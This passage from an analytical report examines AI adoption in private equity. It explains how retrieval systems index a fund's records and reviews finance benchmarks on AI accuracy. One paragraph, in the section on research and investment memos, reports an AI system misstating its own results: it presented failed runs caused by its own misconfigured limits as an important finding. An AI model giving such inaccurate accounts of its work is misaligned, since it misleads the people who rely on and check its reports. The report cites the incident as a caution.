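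Individual companies have reported larger gains in narrower areas. Bain's *Global Private Equity Report* (2025) says that Cengage, an education company partly owned by Apollo, saved 40% on certain kinds of content production. Vista, which specialises in software companies, reported that coding productivity rose by up to 30% at companies that had widely adopted AI coding tools. But a September 2024 Bain survey of investors with $3.2 trillion in assets found that fewer than 20% of their companies were using AI regularly and getting concrete results.

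More recent evidence is also mixed. Grant Thornton's *Private equity insights*, a 2026 survey, found that 46% of private equity leaders were expanding AI across their business functions, but only 24% reported revenue growth from it. AI could still have cut costs without raising revenue.

Hugh MacArthur, who chairs Bain's private equity practice, reached a similar view in *Where AI Is (and Isn’t) Creating Value*, a Bain podcast published on 1 September 2026. The podcast draws on interviews with Vista's Robert Smith, Hg's David Toms, Advent's John Maldonado, CVC's Rob Lucas, KKR's Stavros and Apollo's David Sambur. MacArthur saw "a tremendous amount of experimentation, but not yet a lot of transformation" at investment firms and the companies they own, and thought that people were adapting more slowly than the technology. In an earlier episode of Bain's *Dry Powder*, in mid-2025, he had also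 found plenty of enthusiasm but no deep impact. Bain advises private equity firms on such changes, so it has some interest in telling them that the hard part is still to come.

### Whether saved time improves returns

An LP benefits from a manager's software only if the fund earns more or charges less. The Chinese investor ION Analytics interviewed doubted that efficiency would be enough and called its effect on fund performance "the more important question".

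Lower staff costs don't seem to be the main way firms benefit from the time AI saves. No firm told ION Analytics that it expected to cut hiring because of AI. In venture capital, however, Hellmann and colleagues say many firms are cutting analyst jobs or leaving them unfilled. If a firm keeps the same staff, the value of the saved hours depends on how people use them, such as to examine more companies or ask harder questions about the ones they already have. Several of the venture investors also considered writing memos an important way for junior staff to learn, so a firm that automates memos may later have partners with less practice.

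Competition could take away part of the gain. A buyer that can assess a company in half the time may win a deal before others are ready, but if every buyer can do this, the seller gets more offers sooner. Hellmann and colleagues expect a similar effect in venture capital, with bargaining power moving from investors to founders as the same tools spread. A fund's own records are harder to copy than the tools. Hughes argued at the Milken conference that AI will strengthen established firms because new ones have no comparable history to search. That argument favours an index like Capsa's over a tool that searches public information, at least for customers with long histories.

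Easier access to records of past deals can also lead a firm to rely too heavily on them. Hellmann and colleagues cite Bonelli (2025), which found that venture firms that adopted AI shifted towards startups resembling earlier successes. They became better at predicting common outcomes, such as whether a startup would raise more money, but worse at picking companies with breakthrough innovations. The harm may be smaller in buyouts, which depend less on rare, very large successes. Firms can also use their records to challenge their habits. Advent uses its tool to question the assumptions behind each new proposal, drawing on 13 years of investment memos, including those for deals it turned down.

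The largest benefit might come from a few important discoveries rather than many small time savings. Suppose a search finds an old memo showing that a target's main customer nearly left three years ago, and the fund decides not to invest $60 million that it would have lost. At $67,000 per person per year, that search would be worth as much as the time about 900 people lose in a year. Press coverage of Capsa's funding round does not describe such a case.

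Evidence on returns will take years. MacArthur told the Milken audience that companies sold from buyout funds in 2025 had been held for seven years on average. At that pace, a company that a fund bought with Capsa's help in 2024 would be sold in about 2031. Even then, interest rates, the price paid and the quality of the company's managers would also affect its return. Researchers would also have few cases to compare within a fund that makes only a dozen or so investments.

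## How does software index a fund's records and answer questions from them?

Capsa AI has not published a technical description of its product, but press reports and job adverts outline how it works. Vestbee reports that the index covers an investment firm's own CRM, emails, files and databases, as well as third-party data.

Capsa AI's job adverts are more specific. *Senior AI Engineer* (2026), posted nine days after the funding announcement, lists a pipeline that reads scanned pages with a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images as well as text. It also lists a search cluster that the company runs itself using the open-source search engine OpenSearch, and "domain-aware search strategies", which it does not explain. In *Senior / Staff AI Engineer* (2026), an advert from April, the company asks for experience with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, open-source models and databases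 for embeddings. *Senior Backend Engineer* (2026) adds Kafka and RabbitMQ, programs that hold tasks in a queue, which would help a company process large numbers of documents as they arrive. These components are all common. Capsa has not said exactly how it combines them, but most systems of this kind work in much the same way.

Suppose an employee who joined an imaginary private equity firm in 2024 asks such a system, "Have we looked at a dental-clinic chain before, and why did we pass?" The employee doesn't know that the firm examined Harbour Dental, a chain of 30 clinics, in 2021 under the code name Project Enamel. The CRM lists the company under its legal name, HDC Holdings. SharePoint has five drafts of an investment memo and a scanned copy of the accounts. The minutes of the partners' meeting record only "Enamel: not proceeding". The reason is in an email that one partner sent the next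 day: "Can't get comfortable on Enamel with so many dentists leaving."

### Collecting and reading the records

The system first needs access to the records, which it gets through connectors. A connector is software that lets an AI system read from, and sometimes write to, another program. For example, the firm gives a connector a login for Outlook, and the connector copies the emails it has permission to read. It then checks regularly for new, changed or deleted emails. Other connectors query the program each time someone asks a question instead of copying records in advance.

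Many newer connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to other software. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists some popular ones, including a read-only connector for Postgres databases and one for the chat program Slack that can also post messages. A read-only connector is safer because it can't overwrite a CRM entry by mistake. Carta argues that a private equity CRM now needs an MCP connection or something similar, so that a model can find, for example, which bankers covered healthcare buyouts last year without anyone exporting a spreadsheet.

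A connector can't supply records that the firm no longer has or that sit in a system the connector doesn't reach. If the firm deleted the partner's mailbox when she left, or if she sent her explanation from a personal phone, the index would not contain the reason for turning down Harbour Dental, so even a good search would not find it.

Next, a parser turns each file into text. This is easy for most Word documents. A PDF stores characters and their positions on the page, so the parser has to work out the reading order, and a scanned page is only a picture. Tables are especially difficult. For example, Harbour Dental's accounts might show EBITDA of £6.1 million in 2020 and £4.8 million in 2019. If the parser loses the column headings and produces "EBITDA 6.1 4.8", a model that later reads this line could mix up the years and report that EBITDA fell when it actually rose.

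A vision-language model processes the whole page and can often keep rows and columns together. However, it may replace a smudged number with a different but plausible one, which is harder to notice than the obvious nonsense that older text-recognition software tends to produce. The system should therefore link important figures to the page image so that a person can check them.

An email reply usually quotes the messages before it, so a thread of ten emails may contain the first one ten times. Unless the parser separates new text from quoted text, the copies crowd the search results, and the system may credit a remark to the wrong person. The parser also has to record which email each attachment came with, because that email may be the only evidence that a particular draft went to the partners.

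Most of a company's records may be messages of this sort. To test systems that search internal records, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) generated about 500,000 documents for an imaginary technology company in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*. They tried to match the mix found in real companies. Slack and email account for 395,000 of the documents, and CRM records for 15,000. A private equity firm probably has fewer chat messages and more long reports, but its emails probably still far outnumber its memos.

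### Passages and embeddings

The software then cuts the text into passages, because only one paragraph of a 60-page memo may answer the question. In part of their analysis, Sun and colleagues used passages of 512 tokens, or roughly 380 words. Short passages allow precise results, but a cut can separate a sentence from the context that explains it. For example, "We see this as the main reason not to proceed" is unclear if "this" refers to a paragraph in the previous passage. Systems reduce the problem by letting neighbouring passages overlap and by attaching the document's title, date and deal to each one.

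For every passage, a model then computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Developers train the model to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. When someone asks a question, the system computes an embedding for it as well and looks for the passages closest to it. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cosine similarity(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

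You get a · b by multiplying each number in the first list by the corresponding number in the second and adding up the results. |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The similarity is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, which usually means the texts have little in common.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. In this example, the question about dental clinics is (0.8, 0.6), a passage about orthodontic practices is (0.6, 0.8) and a passage about an office lease is (−0.6, 0.8). Each has length 1. The orthodontic passage scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the lease scores 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The system can therefore find the orthodontic passage even if it shares no words with the question.

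Storing the embeddings is not very demanding. For a firm with two million documents of ten passages each, and embeddings of 1,024 four-byte numbers:

2,000,000 × 10 × 1,024 × 4 bytes ≈ 82 GB

An index of 20 million passages fits in the memory of one large server. Comparing a question with every passage would take about 20 billion multiplications, so most systems use an approximate search, which examines only the most promising part of the collection. This is much faster but occasionally misses a close match.

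Similarity is less useful for finding the right document in a company's records than on the web. Sun and colleagues took 1,000 documents from each of three collections and compared each document with its ten nearest neighbours. The average cosine similarity was 0.83 in both their synthetic company and the real records of Onyx, the AI software company where several of the researchers work, but 0.69 in a collection of web documents. When many documents are close to the right one, a search can more easily return the wrong one. A private equity firm's memos may be even more alike, because they follow a template and discuss the same kinds of risk. A memo about a chain of veterinary clinics, with a section on vets leaving, could score nearly as high as the one about Harbour Dental.

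### Names, drafts and access rights

The system also has to recognise that Harbour Dental, HDC Holdings and Project Enamel are names for the same company. It can compare names, web addresses, the people on each email and the dates, and a language model can judge doubtful cases. It then gives every passage about the company the same deal label. Sun and colleagues put project code names in their test documents because such names are often essential for finding the right document but meaningless to outsiders.

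Ordinary names can be hard to match too. *RUBICON* (Wenz, Treutwein and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of counting how many of a university's buildings have a Wikipedia page. This requires matching different versions of each building's name, and MIT's database identifies buildings by number. For Harbour Dental, a single CRM entry with the legal name, trading name and code name would link all three. If nobody filled it in, the software has to find another record that connects them.

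If the system doesn't link Enamel to Harbour Dental, it may never find the partner's email. But if it wrongly links Harbour Dental to a Harbor Dental in Boston, it may give a well-sourced answer about the wrong company.

Drafts of the same document are also hard to tell apart. Suppose the second draft of the Harbour Dental memo valued the company at 11 times EBITDA and the fifth at nine times. Their embeddings would be almost identical, so the search could return either. File names don't help much, since a file called "final" may not be the last version. A better system looks at dates, folders and which version was emailed to the partners. It should keep the earlier drafts, because one may describe a risk that the team cut from later versions. To test how systems handle similar documents, Sun and colleagues made near-copies of some documents with certain facts changed. Twenty of their 500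 questions concern documents that contradict each other.

A fund doesn't let every employee read every document, and some restrictions are legally required. The connector copies each document's list of permitted readers, and the index stores that list with every passage from the document. When someone asks a question, the system should check these lists before it selects the best results. If it picks the ten best passages first and then removes eight that the employee may not see, only two are left, even if the index contains other useful passages that are open to everyone. The system must also remove forbidden text before it reaches the model, because telling the model to keep it secret is not a reliable safeguard.

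Copied access rights can become out of date. If the firm removes an analyst from a deal at nine in the morning and the index next updates at midnight, the analyst can search the deal's documents for another 15 hours. DataRobot's *Introducing ACL Hydration* calls it critical to keep copied access lists synchronised and says security teams block AI projects over the problem. DataRobot sells a product that synchronises these lists, but the risk follows from copying them.

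The original access rights may also be wrong. Many firms have old folders that someone accidentally opened to all staff, which did little harm while nobody knew where to look. Once an index covers those folders, an ordinary question can bring up their contents, so a firm should review its access rights before installing the index.

### From the question to a cited answer

When the employee asks about dental clinics, a typical system runs two searches. One compares embeddings, and the other looks up keywords in an index that lists the passages where each word occurs. A common scoring formula, BM25, ranks a passage higher if it uses a search term often and if the term is rare in the rest of the collection. "Dental" would count for much more than "chain" in this firm's records.

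*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two methods fail in different ways. Keyword search misses documents that use other words, so a search for "pass" would not find the minutes, which say "not proceeding". An embedding search can handle the different wording, but may also return documents on the same topic that don't answer the question, such as a market report on dentistry.

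Because the two searches use different scales, the system can't simply add their scores. Many systems instead combine the rankings, using a method called reciprocal rank fusion. A document's score is the sum, over the lists in which it appears, of:

1 ÷ (k + rank)

The constant k is often 60. The table shows three of the firm's records.

| Record | Keyword rank | Embedding rank | Combined score |
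|---|---|---|---|
| Final memo on Harbour Dental | 3 | 3 | 1/63 + 1/63 = 0.0317 |
| Market report on dentistry | 1 | 10 | 1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307 |
| Partner's email | Not in the list | 4 | 1/64 = 0.0156 |

The memo scores higher than the market report because both searches ranked it fairly high. This is usually sensible, since agreement between two different methods is good evidence that a document is relevant. But with k below 2.6, the report would score higher, because a small k gives first place a much larger advantage.

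The partner's email contains "dentists" but neither "dental" nor "clinic", so the keyword search doesn't return it and it ranks low in the combined results. Even a record ranked 67th in both lists would rank above it. The email is the only record that explains the decision, but a system that passes just the top ten results to the model would probably leave it out. Some systems have a second model that reads the question together with each leading candidate and improves their order. This could move the email up if it were among the candidates.

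The system then gives the question and the selected passages to a language model, which writes an answer from them. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. The model adds a passage number to each claim, and the software turns the number into a link. In its June advert, Capsa AI says its citations let users quickly review the documents behind any AI-generated statement.

A link makes an answer easier to check, but the linked passage may not support the claim, and links can't reveal documents that the search missed. Missed documents are a serious problem for the first half of the employee's question, because all ten of the top passages might come from the Harbour Dental memo even if the firm has also examined two other chains. Grouping the results by deal would help, which is another reason to label every passage correctly. If the search finds nothing, the answer should be that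 no record of a dental-clinic chain was found, since a failed search doesn't prove that the firm never looked at one.

In *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data*, Choubey, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested systems on 39,190 records created for an imaginary business, including documents, meeting transcripts and Slack messages. Some of the questions could not be answered from the records. The best systems averaged only 32.96 on the benchmark. The main obstacle was retrieval, since systems often failed to find all the evidence and then reasoned from the part they had. Current models would do better than those from June 2025, but even a very good model can't use evidence that the search hasn't found.

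Software can answer the second half of the question, why the firm passed, only if someone wrote down the reason. Startup Mag reports that Capsa indexes "decision outcomes", which need not include the reasons behind them. Without the partner's email, the firm would have only minutes recording the refusal and a memo listing three risks: departing dentists, new local competitors and the cost of debt. A model could present the risk with the longest description as the reason and cite the memo. That answer would look well supported but might be wrong. A better answer would state that the records don't give a reason, list the risks from the memo and name the partners who attended the meeting.

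Intapp, which also sells software to private capital firms, advertises a tool that searches the history of a firm's investment committee for "pass rationales", the reasons it turned down deals. Any such tool works much better if the partners write two or three sentences after each refusal, because better search can't recover reasons that nobody recorded. Writing them would take a few minutes per deal.

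### What an agent adds

In the simplest form of retrieval-augmented generation, the software searches once and the model answers from the results. An agent can read the results and search again. In the dental example, it would find the name Project Enamel in the memo and search for "Enamel". That second search would return the minutes and the partner's email, which the first search had missed or ranked low.

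This ability to follow a clue seems to make a large difference. *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built at Microsoft that works on top of a company's existing search system. It can search, find text within a document, open a document and summarise it. When the researchers removed features one at a time, they found that the largest improvement, 5.9-fold, came from replacing a single search with repeated use of tools. On BRIGHT, a test of difficult searches, the agent's recall for the top result was 49.6%, 21.8 percentage points higher than the best embedding method.

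Agents still need to learn how each tool works. *A-RAG* (2026) gives an agent separate tools for keyword and embedding search, and instructs it to use keywords of one to three words. "Albert Einstein" is a better keyword than "the person who invented the telephone", because few documents will contain that exact longer phrase. To find dental clinics, an agent might try "dental", "orthodontic" and "dentist" in turn.

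An agent can also write longer documents, such as the first draft of an investment memo. Suppose the firm is now considering another chain, Northgate Dental, and has access to its data room. An employee asks for a draft in the firm's usual format. The agent might first read the template and a few recent memos, then list the sections it has to fill. It searches the data room for revenue by clinic, the dentists' contracts and the lease terms. It writes and runs a short program to calculate growth and profit margins, which is more reliable than having a language model do long arithmetic in text.

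It then searches the firm's own records and finds Harbour Dental. The partners turned that company down because dentists were leaving, so the agent looks for the same problem at Northgate and puts the comparison in the risks section. Finally, it writes the memo with citations and marks any gaps, such as a missing staff list for 2025. The deal team checks the draft and decides what to recommend.

Capsa appears to have built the parts needed for this. Its June adverts describe its own framework for running agents, another for running code that can pause a program partway through and resume it later, an editor, and tools for writing in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and email. Part of the Series A will pay for further work on agents, so this side of the product is still changing.

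*DRBench* (2025), a public test of similar work, contains 100 tasks in which an agent writes a report from public web pages and a company's private emails, slides, chats and spreadsheets. The agent has to pick out the relevant facts from mostly irrelevant material and combine them. An investment memo also requires a financial model and a recommendation on which a firm may stake tens of millions of dollars.

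Longer tasks give errors more chances to spread. If the parser swapped the years in Northgate's accounts, the agent would calculate the wrong growth rate, use it in the forecast and get the wrong price, even though every figure would link to a real document. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and a memo takes 20 steps. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, about 67% of the memos will be free of mistakes. In practice, agents catch some of their own errors, and a good workflow has a person check the main inputs before the agent uses them. It should also require approval before the agent sends an email or changes a CRM record.

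### A prebuilt index or a live search

If an agent can search repeatedly, a firm might not need an index. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code already navigate large software projects by listing folders and searching files for exact text, often with a command called grep. An agent could in principle search a fund's systems the same way. That would save the firm from maintaining a second copy of its records and weaken Capsa's case for its main product.

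Several studies support live search. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), an agent with ordinary command-line tools and no embeddings or index clearly outperformed strong keyword and embedding systems on several standard search tests. *Keyword search is all you need* (2026) reports that a keyword-searching agent performed about as well as a conventional system. That system was a fairly weak baseline, though, because it could retrieve at most five passages and used Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

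In a more detailed comparison, Sen and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC gave agents 116 questions about long chat histories and let them use either exact text search or embeddings. When the search results went straight into the agent's working text, exact search was more accurate with all ten combinations of model and agent software. Claude Opus 4.6, running in the researchers' own software, answered 93.1% of the questions correctly with exact search and 83.6% with embeddings. In Claude Code, it scored 76.7% and 75.0%, so the result also depended on the software around the model.

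Exact-text search did not keep its advantage in every test. When the agent had to open a separate file to see its results, embeddings won in five of the ten combinations. In a second experiment on full histories, Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better in the researchers' own software with embeddings (92.2%) than with exact-text search (89.7%). Each history had only 39 to 66 chat sessions, and a fund has far more to search. Many of the answers were exact dates, numbers or preferences, which favours exact-text search, whereas the answer to a question such as "Why did we pass?" is an explanation.

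Live search is slow on large collections. *GrepSeek* (2026) trained an agent to search 21 million Wikipedia passages directly, about as many as the firm with two million documents would have. Repeatedly scanning all 14 GB of text was too slow to be practical, so the system first used a method inspired by keyword indexes to rule out documents that couldn't match, then searched the rest in parallel.

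Live search also repeats work. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) measured how Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex find files. Searching took up 57% to 89% of the agents' turns and 22% to 50% of the cost, depending on the model and how the folders were arranged. Agents needed three to six search turns per task when the files had descriptive names and were in a single folder, but seven to 16 when the files had random names and were in deeply nested folders. Agents kept no memory between sessions, so 42% of their folder listings repeated one from another session. A fund with 20 years of poorly named files would be closer to the case with random names and nested folders, and it would pay for the same search each time an employee asked a question.

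An index can also let an agent narrow down a set of documents before reading any of them, instead of giving it a list of ten passages. In *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe their interface for this, IndexAct. The agent sets a condition, and the index returns the number of matches. For the dental question, the agent might find 900 documents that contain "dental" or "orthodontic", then 40 that also contain "investment committee", and read only those 40. If they prove useless, it can go back to the set of 900 and try another condition.

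IndexAct outperformed the other systems on all five tests, and its accuracy held up as the collection grew. The researchers also examined what fills an agent's working text during a search, using 100 questions and a small model, GPT-5.4-nano. Searching the files directly was more selective than using a standard keyword index: text from outside the documents marked as evidence took up 52.0% of the working text with direct search and 74.4% with the index. Much of IndexAct's appeal is that it combines similar control with the speed of an index. A fund would also need to apply access rights to the counts, because an analyst who learns that six recent documents mention a company may be able to guess that the firm is trying to buy it.

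The case for live search is stronger for data already in tables. Wenz and colleagues leave each database and email system where it is and add a translation layer that turns the results into tables. They argue that "a text index is not a join engine", meaning that it can find documents but can't reliably match two complete lists. A partner might ask which healthcare companies the firm turned down and later saw sold for a higher price. Answering requires full lists of rejected deals from the CRM and sale prices from another database. Retrieving only the ten most relevant passages would give a few examples at best.

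Their system, RUBICON, correctly answered all seven questions in their test when asked in plain English. The ordinary agents they compared it with got none right, though one got two right after the researchers told it which sources to use. The argument about complete lists doesn't depend on these scores, but seven questions are too few to establish how much better the method is, and the team designed both the test and the system.

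Live queries also handle access rights better, because the original system checks them each time. *Data Product MCP* (2026) describes a connector that confirms the user's access and checks the request against the company's data rules before running a query. A prebuilt index can get much of the same protection if permissions for the few passages about to be used are checked in the original system. This adds a short delay but avoids relying on the previous night's list of permitted readers.

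A private equity firm will probably want both methods, with live queries for current figures and CRM records, and an index for old memos, scans and email threads. The studies of direct search mostly used clean text, but many of a fund's most valuable documents are scans or PDFs with complicated tables. An agent can't search a scan for a word until software has read it, so it makes sense to do that reading once and save the result. It also makes sense to save other findings, such as that HDC Holdings is Harbour Dental, or which of five drafts the partners saw.

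Any competitor can use embeddings and rank fusion, so these are unlikely to set Capsa's index apart if general-purpose agents keep getting better at searching. Careful parsing, matching and version control would be harder to replace. An index can also preserve material that live search can't reach, such as documents from a data room that closed years ago, if the firm had the right to keep them.

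## How accurate is AI on financial documents and deal work?

Capsa AI does not appear to have published any accuracy tests of its software. The 90% satisfaction score from 2024 shows that early customers liked the product, but it doesn't measure how often the answers were right. The available evidence is about the AI models that products like Capsa's rely on. It gives only a rough idea of how a finished product would perform, because the software around a model also affects the results. In PwC's experiment with long chat histories, for example, the same Claude model did much better in one program than in another.

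In these tests, models are good at finding and summarising facts in financial documents but much less dependable at valuing a company, comparing it with others or deciding which facts matter.

### Questions about public companies

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, developed the 537 questions in *Finance Agent v1.1* with finance experts. They are the kind of questions an entry-level analyst might get, and range from easy ones, such as finding Salesforce's revenue in one quarter, to hard ones, such as working out how much Amazon could spend on acquisitions, given its cash and a limit on its debt. The model being tested works as an agent, with tools for searching the web and the US regulator's database of company filings. Another AI model then marks its answer against the experts' answer.

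In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 48.3% on an early version of the test, The Decoder reported. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 64.37%, a result Anthropic quoted in *Agents for financial services*. Vals AI revised the questions and marking in between, so the 16-point rise is only a rough measure of progress.

Vals AI then made a harder version of the test, *Finance Agent v2*. It has 927 questions at the level of a second- or third-year investment banking analyst, and the crucial fact is often in a footnote. Three AI models grade each answer against several checks. An answer that fails a "dealbreaker" check scores zero, while one that misses only smaller points gets partial credit. Each model being tested takes the test three times. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 51.51%, 13 points lower than on the old version.

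Gemini 4 Argon led version 2 with 65.40% in October 2026, when Vals AI replaced that version with version 2.1. As of 25 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on version 2.1, 69.5%, among the 15 models compared in Vals AI's *Vals Index*. Much of the apparent gain comes from the change of version, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.59% on version 2 and 67.8% on version 2.1.

Partial credit also makes the results look better than they are. On version 2, the best model passed every check on only about half the questions (Vals AI gives 50.88% in one place and 55.79% in another). Vals AI lists no score for human analysts, who would also miss some points, so the test can't show how far the models are from replacing them.

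The scores vary widely by question type. The table shows the best score by any model on seven of version 2's nine types.

| Type of question | What it involves | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| General qualitative | Summarising and comparing parts of filings | 83.4% |
| General quantitative | Extracting reported figures and calculating from them | 81.8% |
| Market analysis | Measuring and explaining share price moves | 79.7% |
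| Adjustments | Reconciling official profit with measures such as adjusted EBITDA | 60.5% |
| Comparables | Valuing a company against similar ones | 52.0% |
| Precedents | Working out the multiples paid in past acquisitions | 49.8% |
| Financial modelling | Building a forecast and valuing it | 34.5% |

The weak results are in the areas a private equity firm relies on to price a deal. Adjustments determine EBITDA, and comparables and precedents determine the multiple applied to it. If EBITDA is $12 million and an agent arrives at a multiple of 11 instead of 10, the fund could overpay by $12 million.

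Models do better on a separate Vals AI test of building financial models in Excel. Claude Fable 5.1 led the first version, the *Excel Modeling Benchmark*, with 76.67%, and Fable 5.2 scored 77.4% on the current version. The 34.5% on Finance Agent is probably lower in large part because of how that test is marked. One wrong input can make the final value wrong and reduce the score to zero. Vals AI describes a small model whose valuation came close to the expected numbers but still failed most of the checks.

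OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* (10 September 2026) calls GPT-6 Astra "state of the art" at retrieving information, financial reasoning and producing documents. But on version 2 of Vals AI's Finance Agent benchmark, which tests financial research, the model scored 53.54% and ranked 34th of 81. It scored higher on Excel modelling, at 72.7%, but still trailed the leading Claude and Gemini models.

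The results support Capsa's decision to use other companies' models interchangeably. On version 2, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $9.03 per question, while GLM 5.3 Flash cost 10 cents and scored less than a percentage point lower. A product that can switch models could use a cheap one for routine extraction and spend more on valuation.

Work on a real deal would be harder than Finance Agent in that a private company's accounts, unlike listed companies' filings, may be unaudited and may not follow a standard format. But finding documents would be easier, because a deal team usually has the target's documents in a single data room and its agent doesn't have to search the web for them.

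### Long contracts and company records

Private credit funds depend on credit agreements, which set the terms of a company's loans and often run to more than 200 pages. Vals AI's *CorpFin* tests how well models understand them, with 858 questions about 43 agreements. Some questions have simple factual answers, such as the name of the borrower's lawyers, while others require judgement, such as whether the contract defines EBITDA in an unusual way.

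A Vals AI test asked each question about an agreement in three forms, giving the model only the pages it needed, about 80 pages that included the answer, or as much of the agreement as it could take in. Claude Opus 5 had the top score, 73.19%, in August 2026. Vals AI has since retired the test because scores had levelled off.

In the first two forms, the model always has the right pages, so a failed search can't explain a wrong answer. Many questions are hard for other reasons. A contract may define a term in one place and use it a hundred pages later, or contain several similar tables, only one of them relevant. Some of the lost marks may also come from flaws in the test, since two good lawyers could disagree about whether a clause is unusual.

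The task is harder when a system also has to find the evidence. In the 2025 test by Choubey and colleagues, scores were low mainly because systems missed evidence. That test used different questions and scoring from CorpFin, so comparing the two doesn't show how much accuracy is lost in searching. A fund would need to test search and reading separately to find that out.

### Charts and scanned tables

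*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 tasks that people find easy. One task is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try in Google's test in November. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

The 73% is the share of errors that were visual, not the share of charts that models misread. A model that is right 97% of the time makes three errors in 100 answers, and about two of those would be visual if the 73% applied to it. The two examples in the paper's introduction, the mugs and a neon sign, are also very different from a set of accounts.

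The result matters most for charts without printed values, where the reader has to judge a bar's height against an axis or match a line's colour to the legend. If the seller has the spreadsheet behind a chart, the deal team should ask for it. Reading scanned tables depends more on recognising text and keeping it in the right column. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another visual test from November, lists text recognition among the abilities that models still have difficulty with. Before its developers added GPT-6 Astra, all eight models had failed 461 of its 2,876 items (16%) in all three attempts. GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities, and other models led in several of the rest, so the best model for reading scans may not be the best for writing a memo.

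Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning time helped much less with visual tasks than with text, so letting a model think for longer doesn't reliably fix a misread scan. Checking that the columns add up can work better. If software reads a cost of 4.8 as 4.3, the column no longer adds up to the printed total. But if it swaps the headings of two years, as in the Harbour Dental example, both columns still add up, and only a comparison with the original page will reveal the mistake.

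Models can also be inconsistent. The five best averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Two members of a deal team could therefore word the same question differently and get different answers.

### Research and investment memos

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested whether models can do its staff's work. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each meeting 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for human work. All the output would still have needed revision or been rejected if an employee had submitted it.

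Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of the six models, including the two that top Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard for employees on any task.

In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A similar error could easily happen in an investment memo. If one clinic's December sales were missing from the data room, an agent drafting a memo on a chain of dental clinics might report a fall in revenue at the end of the year and link every figure to a real document.

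Epoch used only a few tasks, and none was an investment memo. It had also removed a chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do well enough, so the scores leave out some work AI can already handle. Having a template and old memos to copy may not make a memo easier than Epoch's research, because Hong and colleagues found that models were relatively weak at picking up patterns from examples. Even with many samples of Epoch's graphics, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart.

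Professional analysts also scored slightly higher than AI on Deep FinResearch Bench, a test of complete financial reports. They averaged 2.84 on a four-point quality scale and AI averaged 2.31, according to *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*, a buyer's guide from AllMind, which sells AI research software. A draft of that quality could save an analyst time, but someone should read it before it goes to the firm's partners.

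### How errors accumulate, and what checking costs

If each step in writing a memo succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance that all n succeed is:

chance of no errors = pⁿ

Ten steps at 95% each give 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The table shows how quickly the result changes.

| Accuracy of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
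| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

Real errors are seldom independent. If an agent mistakes thousands of dollars for millions at the start, every later figure will be wrong too, while a clean scan may cause no errors at any step. This clustering makes an error-free memo more likely than the formula suggests, but it also means a bad memo may contain many errors.

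Checking an agent's work between steps makes the final result much more likely to be correct. Suppose each step is right 95% of the time, which gives a 60% chance of getting ten steps right. If a check catches 80% of the errors and someone corrects them before the agent continues, each step is right 99% of the time and the chance rises to 90%. Checks are most valuable early, on the figures that everything else depends on, such as the target's EBITDA.

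A model that misread a scan may misread it again when asked to verify the number. Arithmetic tests, a second model from another company and a person looking at the original page are more independent checks.

Citations make human review faster, but someone still has to open them. Hong and colleagues note that people have to evaluate the output and fix each mistake, but don't estimate how long this takes. To see what that time depends on, suppose a memo takes 40 hours to write by hand, and an agent's draft contains 120 figures, six of them wrong.

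| Task | Hours with links to the exact passage | Hours without links |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the figures (one minute or five minutes each) | 2 | 10 |
| Correcting six errors and whatever depends on them | 3 | 3 |
| Judging the argument and looking for gaps | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 13 | 21 |

The draft saves 27 hours in the first case and 19 in the second. When the links are good, judging the argument takes the most time, and better citations would do little to shorten it. Neither Capsa nor its investors have said whether the 20% time saving that early users reported accounts for time spent checking.

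Checking a random sample of 30 figures would save more time, but the sample would contain an average of only 1.5 of the six errors, and about one time in six it would contain none. Sampling can therefore show that a draft is poor, but the draft still won't be safe to use because errors outside the sample remain. A reviewer who can't check everything should start with the figures that would change the price or the decision, much as Vals AI does with its dealbreakers.

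### Why missed documents are harder to notice

A reviewer can check a wrong number against its source, but has no citation to check when the search misses a document. Suppose Northgate Dental, the imaginary chain from earlier, has 40 supply contracts, and one lets the supplier cancel if the company changes hands. If the search misses that contract because it is a poor scan, the memo may state that no such clause exists, with correct citations to the other 39.

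Researchers describe these two kinds of error with two measures:

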